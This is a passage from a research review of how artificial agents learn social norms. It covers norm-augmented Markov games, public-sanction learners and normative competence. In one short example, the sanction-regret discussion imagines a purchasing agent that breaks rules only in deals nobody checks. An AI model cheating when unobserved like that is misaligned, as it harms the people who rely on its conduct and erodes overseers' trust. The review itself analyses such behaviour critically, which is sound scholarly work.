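*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) comes closer to learning a norm from behaviour. Its model learns which moves are permitted at a crossing from one written rule and demonstrations by simulated drivers, who may enter only on green, with no emergency vehicle and no pedestrian within three metres. The model also assumes that every situation has at least one permitted move, because everything would count as obligatory in a situation with none. In situations close to those demonstrated, even a simple lookup table could detect violations. The written rule mattered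 in the roughly 81 situations that the demonstrations never included.

Several robot projects rely on labels or instructions instead of observing a community. *How to Learn from Videos through Recursive Self-Improvement for Socially Proactive Intelligence?* (2026) trains a system to sort a robot's possible actions into "Should" and "Should Not". *NormAct* (2026) tests whether a robot's planner complies with unstated norms, such as staying out of private rooms, but not whether it can learn a new one. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots, the models receive the house rules in writing. When the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, the models still succeeded in 56 of the 57 cases where they had passed before. An explicit rule can therefore change a robot's behaviour quickly, though the robots didn't have to discover any rules.

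### Vocabulary and motives

All these learners need a vocabulary supplied in advance. Sarathy and colleagues provide the contexts and the actions, and their second agent shows what can happen when a learner isn't sure which context it is in. Cranefield, in *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, says the norms come from "a prespecified language", so his method can't learn a norm that doesn't fit one of its six patterns. Savarimuthu's observers have to be able to recognize a scolding. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their method also needs someone to supply the morally relevant facts, although they note that inverse reinforcement learning needs a list of features too.

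The models also largely assume that there are norms to find. Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm estimates how far people agree that an action is permitted, and it would give an answer even if nobody in the group cared. Cranefield and colleagues include the possibility that there are no norms, but the learner in their experiments adopts the highest-ranked candidates even when "no norms" is more likely, on the grounds that needless caution is safer than breaking a rule.

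These models don't explain why anyone complies. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* mentions rationality, fear of punishment and benevolence as possible reasons, but its method doesn't try to distinguish them. A learned rule also doesn't prove that the agents had a rule in mind. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that their method can usefully describe an agent that is only maximizing a reward, just as describing a chess program as *wanting* to protect its queen can be useful. Oldenburg and Tan's agents also infer rules, but they represent each other's desires as well. Without some account of motives, an observer who has learned that tipping is obligatory can't predict which customers will stop tipping once waiters no longer scold those who don't.

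## Inferring shared norms and individual desires together

People seem to track both what others want and what the norms are. Tan and Ong tested this on 200 Americans, who read about a diner leaving a tray on a restaurant table and a pedestrian dropping crumpled paper in the street. In each story, an onlooker could then object or say nothing. Some participants estimated how likely the characters were to act in these ways, depending on what they wanted and whether there was a norm. Tan and Ong put those estimates into several Bayesian models and compared the models' conclusions with those of other participants, who inferred the norm and the desires from the behaviour.

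Three of the models included both norms and desires. In one, a norm affects behaviour only by changing what people want. In another, norms and desires both affect behaviour but not each other. The third allows both routes, and its average correlation with the participants' conclusions was the highest at 0.94, though the other two were close at 0.91 and 0.93. A model with norms alone did badly, at 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for the litter story. A model with desires alone did better. It scored 0.77 for the litter story, compared with 0.93 for the best model, and both scored 0.94 for the tray story. The evidence that people use a separate idea of a norm therefore comes mostly from the litter story.

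These models cover one choice and one onlooker. Oldenburg and Tan applied the same idea to agents that share an environment for hundreds of steps, in a framework they call a norm-augmented Markov game.

### A Markov game with norms added

Oldenburg and Tan's agents live in a simulated orchard, which combines several games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's test suite for groups of agents. Eating an apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, and each action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so a patch picked bare recovers slowly. They also grow back more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt, and cleaning the river takes time that an agent could spend eating. Colours on the ground mark each agent's territory, but neighbours can still enter it. Each agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles.

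The framework defines a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. A set of such functions is a normative system. The norm is separate from every agent's reward function, so the same test applies to an agent that loves apples and to one that doesn't care for them.

Each agent starts with a probability for every possible norm. This probability is the agent's degree of belief that the group's behaviour, over all agents and steps, complies with the norm at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the violation rate the modeller allows. The agents assume that the same set of norms applies to everyone, which Oldenburg and Tan call "shared normativity".

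Subtracting the belief-weighted penalty for broken norms gives each agent a modified reward:

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Σ P(N | history) × (cost to agent *i* of the norms in N that it has broken)

Here Rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, N is one possible set of norms, and the sum runs over all possible sets. The penalty for violating a norm is intrinsic, so it applies even if nobody sees the violation. When the agent chooses what to do, a norm therefore counts toward the same total as its appetite for apples, although the two remain separate in its beliefs.

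Shared beliefs about norms can sustain themselves in such a game. Oldenburg and Tan call it a normative equilibrium when all agents have converged on the same beliefs about the norms, expect to comply with them at the required rate, and have nothing to gain by acting differently. A modeller can guarantee that a firmly believed set of norms is stable by making the violation costs high enough, so stability in this framework doesn't show that the norms benefit anyone.

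### Writing the rules down

Oldenburg and Tan write norms in a logical language, much as the rule learners did. A prohibition has two parts: the action it covers, and a condition that is true whenever the forbidden effect occurs. In slightly simplified notation, the ban on taking a neighbour's apples is:

⟨Move(*m*, *c*), Apple(*c*) and Foreign(*c*)⟩

Agent *m* must not move to cell *c* if that cell holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.

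An obligation has three parts: a trigger, a goal and a deadline. The cleaner's duty is:

⟨Dirt(river) > 0.3 and Look(*m*) = cleaner, Cleaned(*m*, river), 20⟩

When more than 30% of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. An observer can recognise a broken prohibition immediately, but may have to wait 20 steps to find out that a cleaner has neglected the river.

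A learner has to choose from 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining conditions and numerical thresholds. Many differ only in a number, such as the seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. Others are arbitrary, such as a ban on moving while facing north. The list also includes a duty to sanction violators, although the experiments did not involve sanctions.

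### How the agents plan

Prohibitions are fairly easy to plan around because each one concerns a single move. Obligations can require a long detour, and several can come due at once. The agents therefore switch between two planning modes.

Most of the time the agents use reward-oriented planning. An agent looks for apples and subtracts a penalty for any prohibition it would break on the way. In the experiments that penalty was 1, the same as the value of an apple, so a forbidden apple was worth slightly less than nothing after counting the walk. This mode ignores obligations, so a cleaner may set off for the far end of the orchard when the river is 29% dirty, even though it will soon have a duty to clean the river.

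Once the dirt passes 30%, the cleaner switches to obligation-oriented planning. It stops counting apples and looks for the most efficient way to reach the goal, which earns a reward of 1. It still avoids breaking prohibitions. If a second obligation comes up in the meantime, the cleaner queues it for later.

In both modes, the agent estimates each action's value by simulating up to 20 steps ahead. It repeats this every two steps and discounts rewards by 10% for each step into the future.

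The planner also has to cope with uncertainty about which norms exist. In principle, the agent would weight every possible set of norms by its probability, as the formula for the modified reward requires, but there are far too many sets. Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts:

- **Thresholding.** The agent obeys a norm if its probability is at least 95%, and otherwise ignores it.
- **Sampling.** The agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

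An agent that gives a norm a probability of 40% will never obey it under thresholding and will obey it about 40% of the time under sampling. Thresholding gives steadier behaviour, but sampling makes agents try out rules they aren't sure about, which matters when there is no established community to learn from.

### Inferring a rule from a detour

The learner uses the same planner to interpret other agents' actions. It assumes that one candidate norm is the only norm in force and computes how valuable each available action would be to the observed agent. It then converts these values into probabilities with the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning, using exp(value) instead of exp(−cost).

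Suppose an agent is next to an apple in a neighbour's territory, and one of its own is a couple of steps further on. The near apple is worth 1 and the far one about 0.8, because the agent has to wait for it. Without a rule, the agent has a 45% chance of walking on to its own apple. With a rule against taking the neighbour's apple, the penalty for breaking it reduces the near apple's value to 0, and the chance of walking on rises to 69%.

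The agent walks on, which by Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.69 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.5. The learner starts with a belief of 5% in each candidate rule, so one detour raises its belief in this one to about 7.5%. It takes 14 such detours to get past 95%. Taking the neighbour's apple instead cancels the evidence from slightly more than one detour. The learner can therefore tolerate occasional violations, unlike Scobee and Sastry's method.

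The example depends on the learner already knowing what the agent wants. The game's definition gives each agent its own reward function, but in the experiments an apple is worth 1 to every agent, and the learner's planner uses that value. Oldenburg and Tan's learner updates its beliefs about norms but not about desires. If an agent in the orchard disliked its neighbour's apples, the learner would count the agent's detours as evidence of a rule. Tan and Ong's model estimates both norms and desires.

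To keep the calculation manageable, the learner also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, which is not true when the others are still learning. Without this assumption, it would have to estimate what each agent believes about the norms and how those beliefs affect the agent's behaviour. Some newer systems attempt this. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) introduces a module that lets a language model entering a group keep a separate estimate of each member's belief about the norm.

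The learner also treats the candidate norms separately. With 68 candidates there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of norms, and an exact calculation would have to update the probability of each set. Oldenburg and Tan instead use a mean-field approximation, which keeps one probability for each norm and updates it as if the other norms didn't exist. As a result, the learner can't explain away one norm with another, because a high probability for one never lowers the probability of another that would explain the same behaviour.

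### Learning five rules in 300 steps

Oldenburg and Tan ran four experiments, with 13 runs per condition. In the first, a learner that looked like an egalitarian and used thresholding joined three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of five norms. Two prohibited taking apples from other agents' territory and picking sparse patches. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty and a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples.

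Oldenburg and Tan's learner acquired most of the five norms within the 300 steps. Model-free methods, which adjust an agent's habits by trial and error without a model of the world, need millions. But the comparison favors Oldenburg and Tan's learner, which starts with an accurate model of how the orchard works and a list that includes the correct norms. It also does far more computation at each step.

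The exception was the farmer's duty to pay, where the learner's average belief was only about 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase its assigned cleaner to hand over the apples, which was hard, and the learner often concluded that the duty didn't exist. Oldenburg and Tan point out that people, by contrast, think many obligations apply even though they are hard to meet.

The learner also adopted many rules that nobody held. The table below lists *precision*, the share of the learner's adopted norms that the experienced agents followed, and then *recall*, the share of those agents' norms that the learner adopted. For Cranefield and colleagues, the same terms described trips.

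| Norms in force | After 75 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% / 9% | 6% / 57% |
| 2 | 19% / 27% | 12% / 82% |
| 3 | 24% / 37% | 18% / 83% |
| 4 | 35% / 36% | 22% / 83% |
| 5 | 47% / 25% | 32% / 83% |

With five norms in force, these averages imply that the learner ended up with about 13 rules, of which four were real. Further observation helped it find the real norms, but it picked up false ones even faster. The number of rules it adopted also seems to have depended little on the number of real norms, since the averages suggest roughly 10 to 15 rules in every row, including the row with a single norm. Oldenburg and Tan's figures can't show how many rules the learner adopts in a community with no norms, because precision and recall are both zero in that case whatever the learner does.

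Oldenburg and Tan looked through the individual runs and found two main causes of the learner's mistakes. One is that rules can overlap. A cleaner that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also complies with a rule to clean it whenever it is more than 40% dirty. Its behavior therefore supports both rules, and because the learner treats them separately, accepting the first doesn't lower its confidence in the second. These mistakes are often harmless, since a cleaner that believed both rules would act just like one that believed only the first.

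The other cause is more serious. The learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, although nobody had obeyed such a rule. The river never got that dirty because the experienced agents kept cleaning it. The error may come from how the planner looks ahead. If nobody could move once the river was that dirty, cleaning it early would be more worthwhile, so the learner would count each cleaning as weak evidence for the ban. A learner that believed the ban would be reluctant to move just when someone needed to walk to the river.

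Oldenburg and Tan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and think that better learners should recognise them. However, it is not obvious that the learner made a mistake under the framework's definition of a norm, which is a rule that behaviour almost always complies with, as it did here. The definition doesn't require anyone to have the rule in mind or to object when someone breaks it.

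### What the norms did for the orchard

The second experiment used the same four agents and compared an orchard where the experienced agents followed all five norms with one where they followed none. The agents' total reward climbed steadily only with the norms. The share of apple fields that had dried up stayed low with the norms and rose quickly without them.

Oldenburg and Tan also tested smaller sets of norms. They found that the cleaning obligations made the orchard much better maintained, but the ban on picking sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because the apples it saved for later were offset by the apples that agents had to leave on the trees.

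These results show that the norms suited the orchard, which is unsurprising because Oldenburg and Tan chose both. It is hard to tell how much the newcomer's learning contributed, because three of the four agents knew the norms from the start and the experiment had no version in which the newcomer failed to learn them.

### Passing norms on, and forgetting them

The third experiment gave the agents limited lifespans. There were six agents at a time, with two of different ages in each role. When one died, a "child" with the same role replaced it, starting with a belief of 5% in every norm. Three experienced agents were present at the beginning to establish the norms. All the agents used sampling, drawing a new set of norms every 10 steps.

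Prohibitions passed easily from one generation to the next. The ban on overpicking persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because it applied to every agent and a newborn could learn it from all five others.

The group eventually forgot all of its obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as the learner had needed to pick up most of them in the first experiment. A young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Sampling also interrupted long tasks. An agent on its way to the river would draw a new set of norms after 10 steps, and if the new set didn't include the cleaning duty, the agent would go back to collecting apples.

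This can escalate quickly. Suppose a cleaning job spans two draws. An agent that is 95% sure of the duty will finish the job about 90% of the time, but one that is 60% sure will finish it only 36% of the time. Each abandoned job gives the other agents less evidence that the duty exists, so they become less sure of it and abandon more jobs themselves.

The agents therefore seem to forget the duty at least as much because of how they act as because of how they learn. If a cleaner had finished each job before reconsidering its norms, the duty might have lasted. Oldenburg and Tan had expected obligations to last, but they conclude more cautiously that norms can persist when newcomers have enough chances to watch others practise them.

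### Agreement without punishment

In the final experiment, three agents, one in each role, had nobody to learn from and began with a 5% belief in each of the 68 candidate rules. Because they used sampling, each started by obeying three or four rules picked more or less at random. When one agent obeyed a rule, the others took this as evidence that the rule was real and became more likely to obey it themselves, which the first agent then took as confirmation.

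Over 300 steps, the agents came to agree on some norms even though nobody punished violations. Oldenburg and Tan measure this agreement with two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 95% sure of a norm and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 64%, but the geometric mean, which is very sensitive to low values, is only 21%. The ordinary average rose gradually, and then the geometric mean rose sharply as the last doubtful agents became convinced. The plotted averages cover only norms that ended above the 95% threshold, so they show how agents reach agreement but not how often they fail to.

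Many of the rules that emerged were useless. The most common included bans on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty and when it is more than 60% dirty, each of which appeared in 8 of the 13 runs. In 6 runs, the agents agreed not to move while facing east. A more sensible rule, that egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, also appeared in 8 runs.

The model doesn't favour useful rules. Evidence of compliance strengthens belief in a norm whatever its content, and once an agent believes in the norm, the violation cost discourages the agent from testing whether it would be better off without it. Oldenburg and Tan expect more useful norms to emerge among agents that are choosier about which norms they follow. They also mention a theory that useless rules can help to hold a normative system together, but their experiment doesn't test whether the useless rules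 in it did so.

Agents that invent useless rules could be a problem in a hospital. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for simulated doctors and added what they call practice verification. Every 100 steps, the agents act on the norms they believe in and adjust their beliefs according to how well this works. The researchers took two protocols from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don, which require doctors to use three specific diagnostic tests and to attend a teaching session at fixed intervals. They mixed these with six other candidate rules, drawn from a pool of 30. After 5,000 steps, 20 agents had average beliefs of 0.87 and 0.80 in the two real protocols, higher than in any other rule.

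However, the simulation rewarded agents for complying with the two protocols and penalized them for violations. The agents could therefore learn from practice which rules were the right ones, which they could not have learned by watching colleagues. The same filter would probably also reject a real norm that brings no reward, such as a dress code, even if the clinic's staff took it seriously.

Exceptions are another difficulty. An agent in the orchard can weigh a prohibition against its desire for apples, but it cannot learn that a rule lapses in special circumstances unless that exception is already on its list. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) lets later rules override earlier ones. The system compares expert driving in a traffic simulation with the route that would otherwise seem best, and uses logic programming to turn the differences into readable rules such as "stay on the road". Each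 rule becomes a penalty in the reward function, with larger penalties for newer rules. When the expert drives around a pothole, the system learns to avoid the pothole, and the new penalty outweighs the old one for leaving the road. But the system has no counterpart to shared normativity, because it learns what the expert avoids without inferring whether other drivers would follow the same rule.

### What the agents are given

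The speed of learning in the orchard depends on several things that a newcomer to a real community would not have.

The most obvious limitation is the fixed list of candidate norms. If the experienced agents had followed a norm that wasn't among the 68, the learner could only have picked the nearest substitutes. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply plausible norms, or judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls norm-augmented Markov games a promising route to agents that learn norms quickly, but leaves open how to turn written norms into structures that a machine can reason about reliably. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers work in free text, without a fixed list, but they copy their hosts' irrelevant habits along with the rule.

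The agents also observe the full state of the orchard and every action that anyone takes, so no violation is hidden from them. Oldenburg and Tan's learner relies on evidence from watching others comply, but the language models that Li and colleagues tested in NormGym learned hardly anything from such evidence, even though the newcomer there can also see the whole scene.

Shared normativity is a stronger assumption. It helps when a community has one set of norms. The agents can also handle differences between roles, because the candidate rules include them. But they can't represent two factions that have different norms and no visible mark to distinguish them. The clinic researchers suspect that something like these factions can form within a simulation, when clusters of agents reinforce each other's rules and the whole group never converges.

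Finally, the agents are motivated to comply because Oldenburg and Tan built them that way. This may be reasonable for machines, since engineers can often decide what a machine is motivated to do. But an agent with a violation cost of zero could learn every rule in the orchard and still take its neighbour's apples. Oldenburg and Tan propose sanctions for such agents, which would give them a reason to comply and also show onlookers that a norm exists.

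## Treating norms as whatever a group punishes

Some researchers hold that a group has a norm when its members share a classification of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and bystanders are willing to punish unacceptable conduct. Li and colleagues define norms this way in NormGym, citing a theory by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast.

### Why bystanders punish

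Most theories of norms try to explain why people comply, but *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) concentrates on the people who punish. If a group reliably punishes something, self-interest is enough to make people avoid it. It is harder to explain why bystanders go to the trouble of punishing someone who hasn't harmed them, and how they all come to punish the same things.

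Their model is a market with one seller, two buyers and no authority to enforce contracts. The seller can sometimes save money in a way that one of the buyers would consider a breach of contract. That buyer can only respond by not buying for a while, and a boycott by one buyer isn't enough to deter the seller. Suppose the seller earns 10 a month from each buyer and can save 15 by cutting a corner. Cheating is profitable if one buyer leaves for a month, which costs the seller 10, but not if both do, which costs 20.

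The second buyer has to join in punishing the seller, although she has lost nothing and doesn't care how the seller treats anyone else. She also can't tell what the first buyer would count as a breach, because each buyer's standard is private.

The buyers need a *classification institution*, which is any person, body or process that publicly labels conduct as punishable or not. Hadfield and Weingast borrow the idea from computer science, where a spam filter, for example, labels email. The institution doesn't need any power to punish. A court can fill this role, and in medieval Iceland an official called the Law Speaker did. It works only if everyone uses its labels and knows that everyone else uses them too.

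The labels won't match either buyer's private standard exactly, so each buyer has to decide whether the match is close enough. Suppose the seller's corner-cutting costs the second buyer 8 a month on average, and a month's boycott would cost her 7 in lost trade. If the labels cover half of the corner-cutting she objects to, deterring the seller is worth 4 a month to her, and the boycott pays for itself within two months. If they cover only a twentieth, recovering the lost trade takes about a year and a half, and she may not bother. Her boycott matters even when she isn't the victim because it shows the others that she still supports the arrangement. If she buys as usual, they will stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller can go back to cheating.

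Hadfield and Weingast use this reasoning to explain several familiar features of law. Labels have to be public, clear and fairly stable, since a buyer who can't predict next year's labels has little reason to accept the losses from a boycott now. The institution also has to hear arguments about new cases, because nobody can list every breach in advance. In this account, law needs these features to keep people punishing, whereas philosophers often defend them as fair.

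Real people may punish for other reasons. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) say why people punish is an open question in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, or groups may punish those who fail to punish. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that simulated agents could help researchers tell an innate motive from a strategic one. The essay still assumes self-interest, partly because that assumption doesn't depend on human psychology, so the theory could also apply to machines.

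The theory also distinguishes enforcing a norm from acting on a preference. A bystander enforces a norm only if he punishes according to the group's classification instead of his own sense of right and wrong. In the cafeteria, a diner who scolds because he hates mess isn't enforcing a norm in this sense, even if his scolding sounds the same.

### Learning from a public record of punishments

Hadfield and Weingast describe a stable arrangement but don't explain how its members would learn to take part in it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built software agents that develop norms by watching each other punish. The agents use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to get more reward. They keep their rewards private and share only a record of punishments.

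An agent punishes another by zapping it with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If a second zap hits before the mark fades, the target loses 10 points and drops out of the game for 25 steps. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Not zapping counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where a nearby driver who doesn't honk at you is in effect approving of how you drive.

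Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates whether the group would punish the agent shown in a scene. Each agent also has a built-in incentive to punish as the group does. It gets a small bonus for zapping someone its classifier labels as disapproved, loses twice as much for zapping someone labeled as approved, and gets nothing for not zapping. Agents get no bonus for complying with the norm, so they learn to comply only because being zapped lowers their reward.

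This design can turn a weak pattern into a norm. Suppose that early in training, when the agents act almost at random, they happen to zap idlers in 3% of encounters and workers in 1%. Hardly anyone would call that a norm. But the training procedure gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, so the classifier labels a behaviour as disapproved if agents punish it more often than average. If encounters with idlers and workers are equally common, a well-trained classifier would score idlers at about 60% and workers at about 33%. Agents then gain by zapping idlers and lose by zapping workers, so the gap widens, the classifiers become more confident, and idlers lose more from being zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

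By the same arithmetic, a classifier will pick out something as disapproved in almost any uneven pattern of zapping. Agents in these games also have selfish reasons to zap, such as getting a rival away from food, and the record doesn't separate those zaps from punishments. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first "norm" the agents learn may be as simple as zapping whoever might compete for a visible berry.

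### The blue berries that nobody prefers

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents in two games. In the first, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries, and can replant any patch in another colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half favour green in the same way. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field split evenly between three.

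In the first game, the agents do best if they agree on a colour to plant and share the planting, but they have different favourites, and each would rather eat than plant. To make misbehaviour easier to spot, an agent takes on the colour it last planted and can turn grey when it eats. A grey agent has probably been eating what others planted. In the second game, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

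The comparison agents learned in the same way but had no motive to punish with the group. Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with the motive planted more than half the field in a single colour on average. In both games they also earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting losses from punishment. They zapped about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, but they aimed a larger share of their zaps at agents that departed from the group's usual behaviour.

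Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If the agents happen to plant blue early on and punish idlers, their classifiers learn to approve of blue planting, and they keep planting blue. If the agents ate everything that grew, an all-blue field would give the group more than twice the reward of an evenly mixed one, but a third less than an all-red or all-green one. Switching from blue to red would double the reward per berry for half the agents and leave it unchanged for the other half.

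The blue field is some of the best evidence so far that a model can separate norms from preferences. The agents like the same berries in every run, whichever colour they enforce. An observer who applied inverse reinforcement learning only to their planting could easily conclude that they like blue best.

Learning norms from what a group punishes doesn't favour good norms. In the design by Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent's bonus depends on what other agents punish, not on whether the punishment helps anyone. They warn that in some games the design might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They add that enforcement takes effort, so a norm may not be worth having even when it does some good.

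Vinitsky and colleagues ran two further tests in the pollution game. In the first, each agent learned only from the punishments it had seen itself. The group still did better than agents without the motive, but not as well as with the public record. In the second, they left the classifiers learning instead of freezing them after 50 million steps as usual, and the group's earnings rose sharply and then quickly fell. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once nobody idles, nobody punishes idling, and the classifier may stop classifying idling as wrong. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also prevents the classifier from adapting if the norm changes.

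Norms are more likely to be useful if something selects for usefulness. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a settlement whose members can forage, hunt, clean or stand guard. Cleaning and guarding have no payoff of their own. All members must apply the same table of sanctions, which sets how much people in each role reward or penalize people in every other role. A search program changes the table at random and keeps the changes that raise the group's average payoff minus a penalty for complexity. In one norm that emerged, hunters penalized foragers by 1.45 and rewarded cleaners by 0.60.

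Without sanctions, everyone in the settlement foraged and nobody cleaned. With sanctions, groups did better than groups of altruists and came close to a benchmark in which a program assigned the roles directly. But Yaman and colleagues point out that compulsory sanctions can steer people towards any behaviour. The norms in this model were useful because the search program discarded those that weren't.

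### Normative competence

Hadfield has since argued that AI developers should build machines with *normative competence*, the ability to detect a group's sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust their own behaviour in response. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) said that anyone dropped into an unfamiliar human community could work out its norms by watching. She wants machines to have the same general ability, instead of a stock of norms learned in advance.

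Developers now mostly train AI models on people's preferences between possible answers, or on written principles. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that neither can be complete. They imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. One supplier's salesperson sends emails insulting a racial group, or a political party. Some communities would expect the retailer to drop the supplier over the racial insults but not the political ones. Others would think that a salesperson's opinions have no place in the decision, and others would object to any personal attack. The retailer's instructions about price and quality don't settle the matter, and neither does a general principle such as "respect free speech" until somebody with authority decides how it applies.

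Norms also change. Hadfield's example is mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, when what people expected of each other shifted repeatedly. An audience member asked whether developers could simply extract the model of shared norms that each person already has. Hadfield agreed that people have such models, but said an agent that learned from them once would still need to keep checking what the community was doing.

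That reply is a convincing argument against training a model once and leaving it alone. It is a weaker argument against using preferences or rules at all, since a developer could keep collecting fresh judgements, much as the institutions proposed in the 2026 essay would.

The essay gives normative competence a formal definition. An agent enters a community without knowing its normative environment θ, which has three parts:

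θ = (*C*, *σ*, *π*\*)

*C* classifies each action in each state as permissible or not, *σ* describes how members respond to violations, and *π*\* is the community's stable pattern of behaviour. The agent's reward combines its material payoff with expected sanctions. It starts with beliefs about which environment it is in and updates them from experience. The agent is competent to within ε if, across the communities it might enter, it earns within ε of what an agent that already knew the norms would earn. If the agent can learn some rules only by breaking them and being punished, ε can't be zero.

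An agent could be highly competent and still cheat whenever nobody is looking. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore define *normative compliance* separately, using sanction regret, the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those in the community's stable pattern, with later actions counting for less. For example, a purchasing agent that breaks a rule in ten deals out of a hundred, choosing only deals that nobody will check, is never punished. It may count as fully competent, but its sanction regret is close to ten.

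Much of the essay is about institutions that AI agents could consult, some of them adapted from existing ones. The organizations that certify websites could also certify that an agent meets standards of behaviour, and online ratings could track its record. The main new proposal is Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels would write down a community's standards, produce examples for training, and answer agents' questions as they arise. For example, a retailers' association could set one up to decide how its members' agents should respond to political pressure over suppliers. Members of the public or other authorized groups would make the judgements, under rules that AI developers don't control.

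The agents would also have to punish, for instance by refusing to trade with a company that flouts the law. Otherwise, according to the essay, businesses would have less reason to behave well as machines replaced their human trading partners.

The essay reports no experiments on these proposals. Hadfield said in 2025 that her laboratory was testing whether language-model agents detect a group's rules better when they pay specific attention to punishment. *Normative Modules (2024)* describes a component of this kind, which helps a newcomer learn which institution a group treats as authoritative. The blue berries example is a reason for caution about having machines enforce norms, because if many AI agents punished whatever they saw others punish, they might entrench a pattern that began by chance.

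### Whether enforcement can justify a norm

Groups sometimes punish people who have done nothing wrong and leave real wrongs unpunished. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell themselves mention that the law didn't always require businesses to serve customers of all races. A normatively competent agent running a shop then would have correctly predicted that it could turn away customers of some races without being punished, but it could not have learned from that competence that doing so was wrong.

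Hadfield replies partly that she is explaining norms, not defending them. When someone at her talk asked whether AI agents should be able to change a community's norms, she called it a "should question" for people to settle through their institutions, and said that as a behavioural scientist she wanted to predict how such systems behave. That is a fair defence of the theory, since explaining how a rule survives doesn't endorse it. It is a weaker defence of the engineering proposal, because anyone who builds a machine to follow and enforce local norms has already taken a view on what the machine should do.

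In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people have some protection against unjust norms, because a system that doesn't serve their interests may lose their help in enforcing it. But Hadfield and Weingast note that this protects only the people whose help is essential. If a third buyer joined the market and the first two could still deter the seller on their own, the labels could leave out every wrong done to the newcomer.

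The 2026 essay relies on democracy to fill the gap. It argues that AI agents should respond to "fair" punishment and follow institutions that a community's members can reshape. Both conditions are sensible, but neither follows from the theory of punishment, which would apply just as well to a stable tyranny. The essay also argues that building AI agents to be better than people at upholding social order would be undemocratic, because it would displace people's own ways of choosing their norms. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it offers little guidance when the people a norm harms have no say in it.

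The essay draws on the economist and philosopher Adam Smith, which suggests that it will treat norms as more than what a group punishes. Smith held that a moral person imagines how an impartial and well-informed spectator would judge their conduct. Such a person tries to avoid deserving blame, not just receiving it. For Smith, this includes avoiding conduct that nobody blames but that is still "the natural and proper object of blame".

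Conduct can escape blame because nobody sees it, or because nobody recognizes it as wrong. Sanction regret, the essay's formal version of the spectator, deals only with unseen violations. It compares an agent's conduct with the community's classification, so a shopkeeper who turned customers away in a community that accepted this would have zero sanction regret. The essay calls for agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accidental violation, which leaves some room for dissent. However, the essay doesn't explain how an agent, or the person it works for, could tell when dissent is justified.

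### Visible sanctions and ready-made motives

All of these models make punishment easier to recognize than it usually is. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, every agent knows from the start which events are sanctions, and the offender's colour shows what it has been doing. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers see everything the seller does. Outside a model, a customer may punish a shop by not coming back, and the shopkeeper has to guess whether the customer took offence or moved away.

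The agents' motives are also built into the models. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers punish to protect their future trade, Vinitsky and colleagues reward their agents for punishing in line with the group, and Yaman and colleagues require theirs to punish. Even Oldenburg and Tan's agents, which followed norms without punishment, were designed to lose utility when they violated one.

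## Why rules with no direct benefit may stabilise a group

Human societies have many rules about clothes, greetings and food that bring nobody any obvious benefit, even though enforcing them takes effort. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that these "silly rules" help the members of a group see whether it still enforces the rules that matter.

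### How the Awá make arrows

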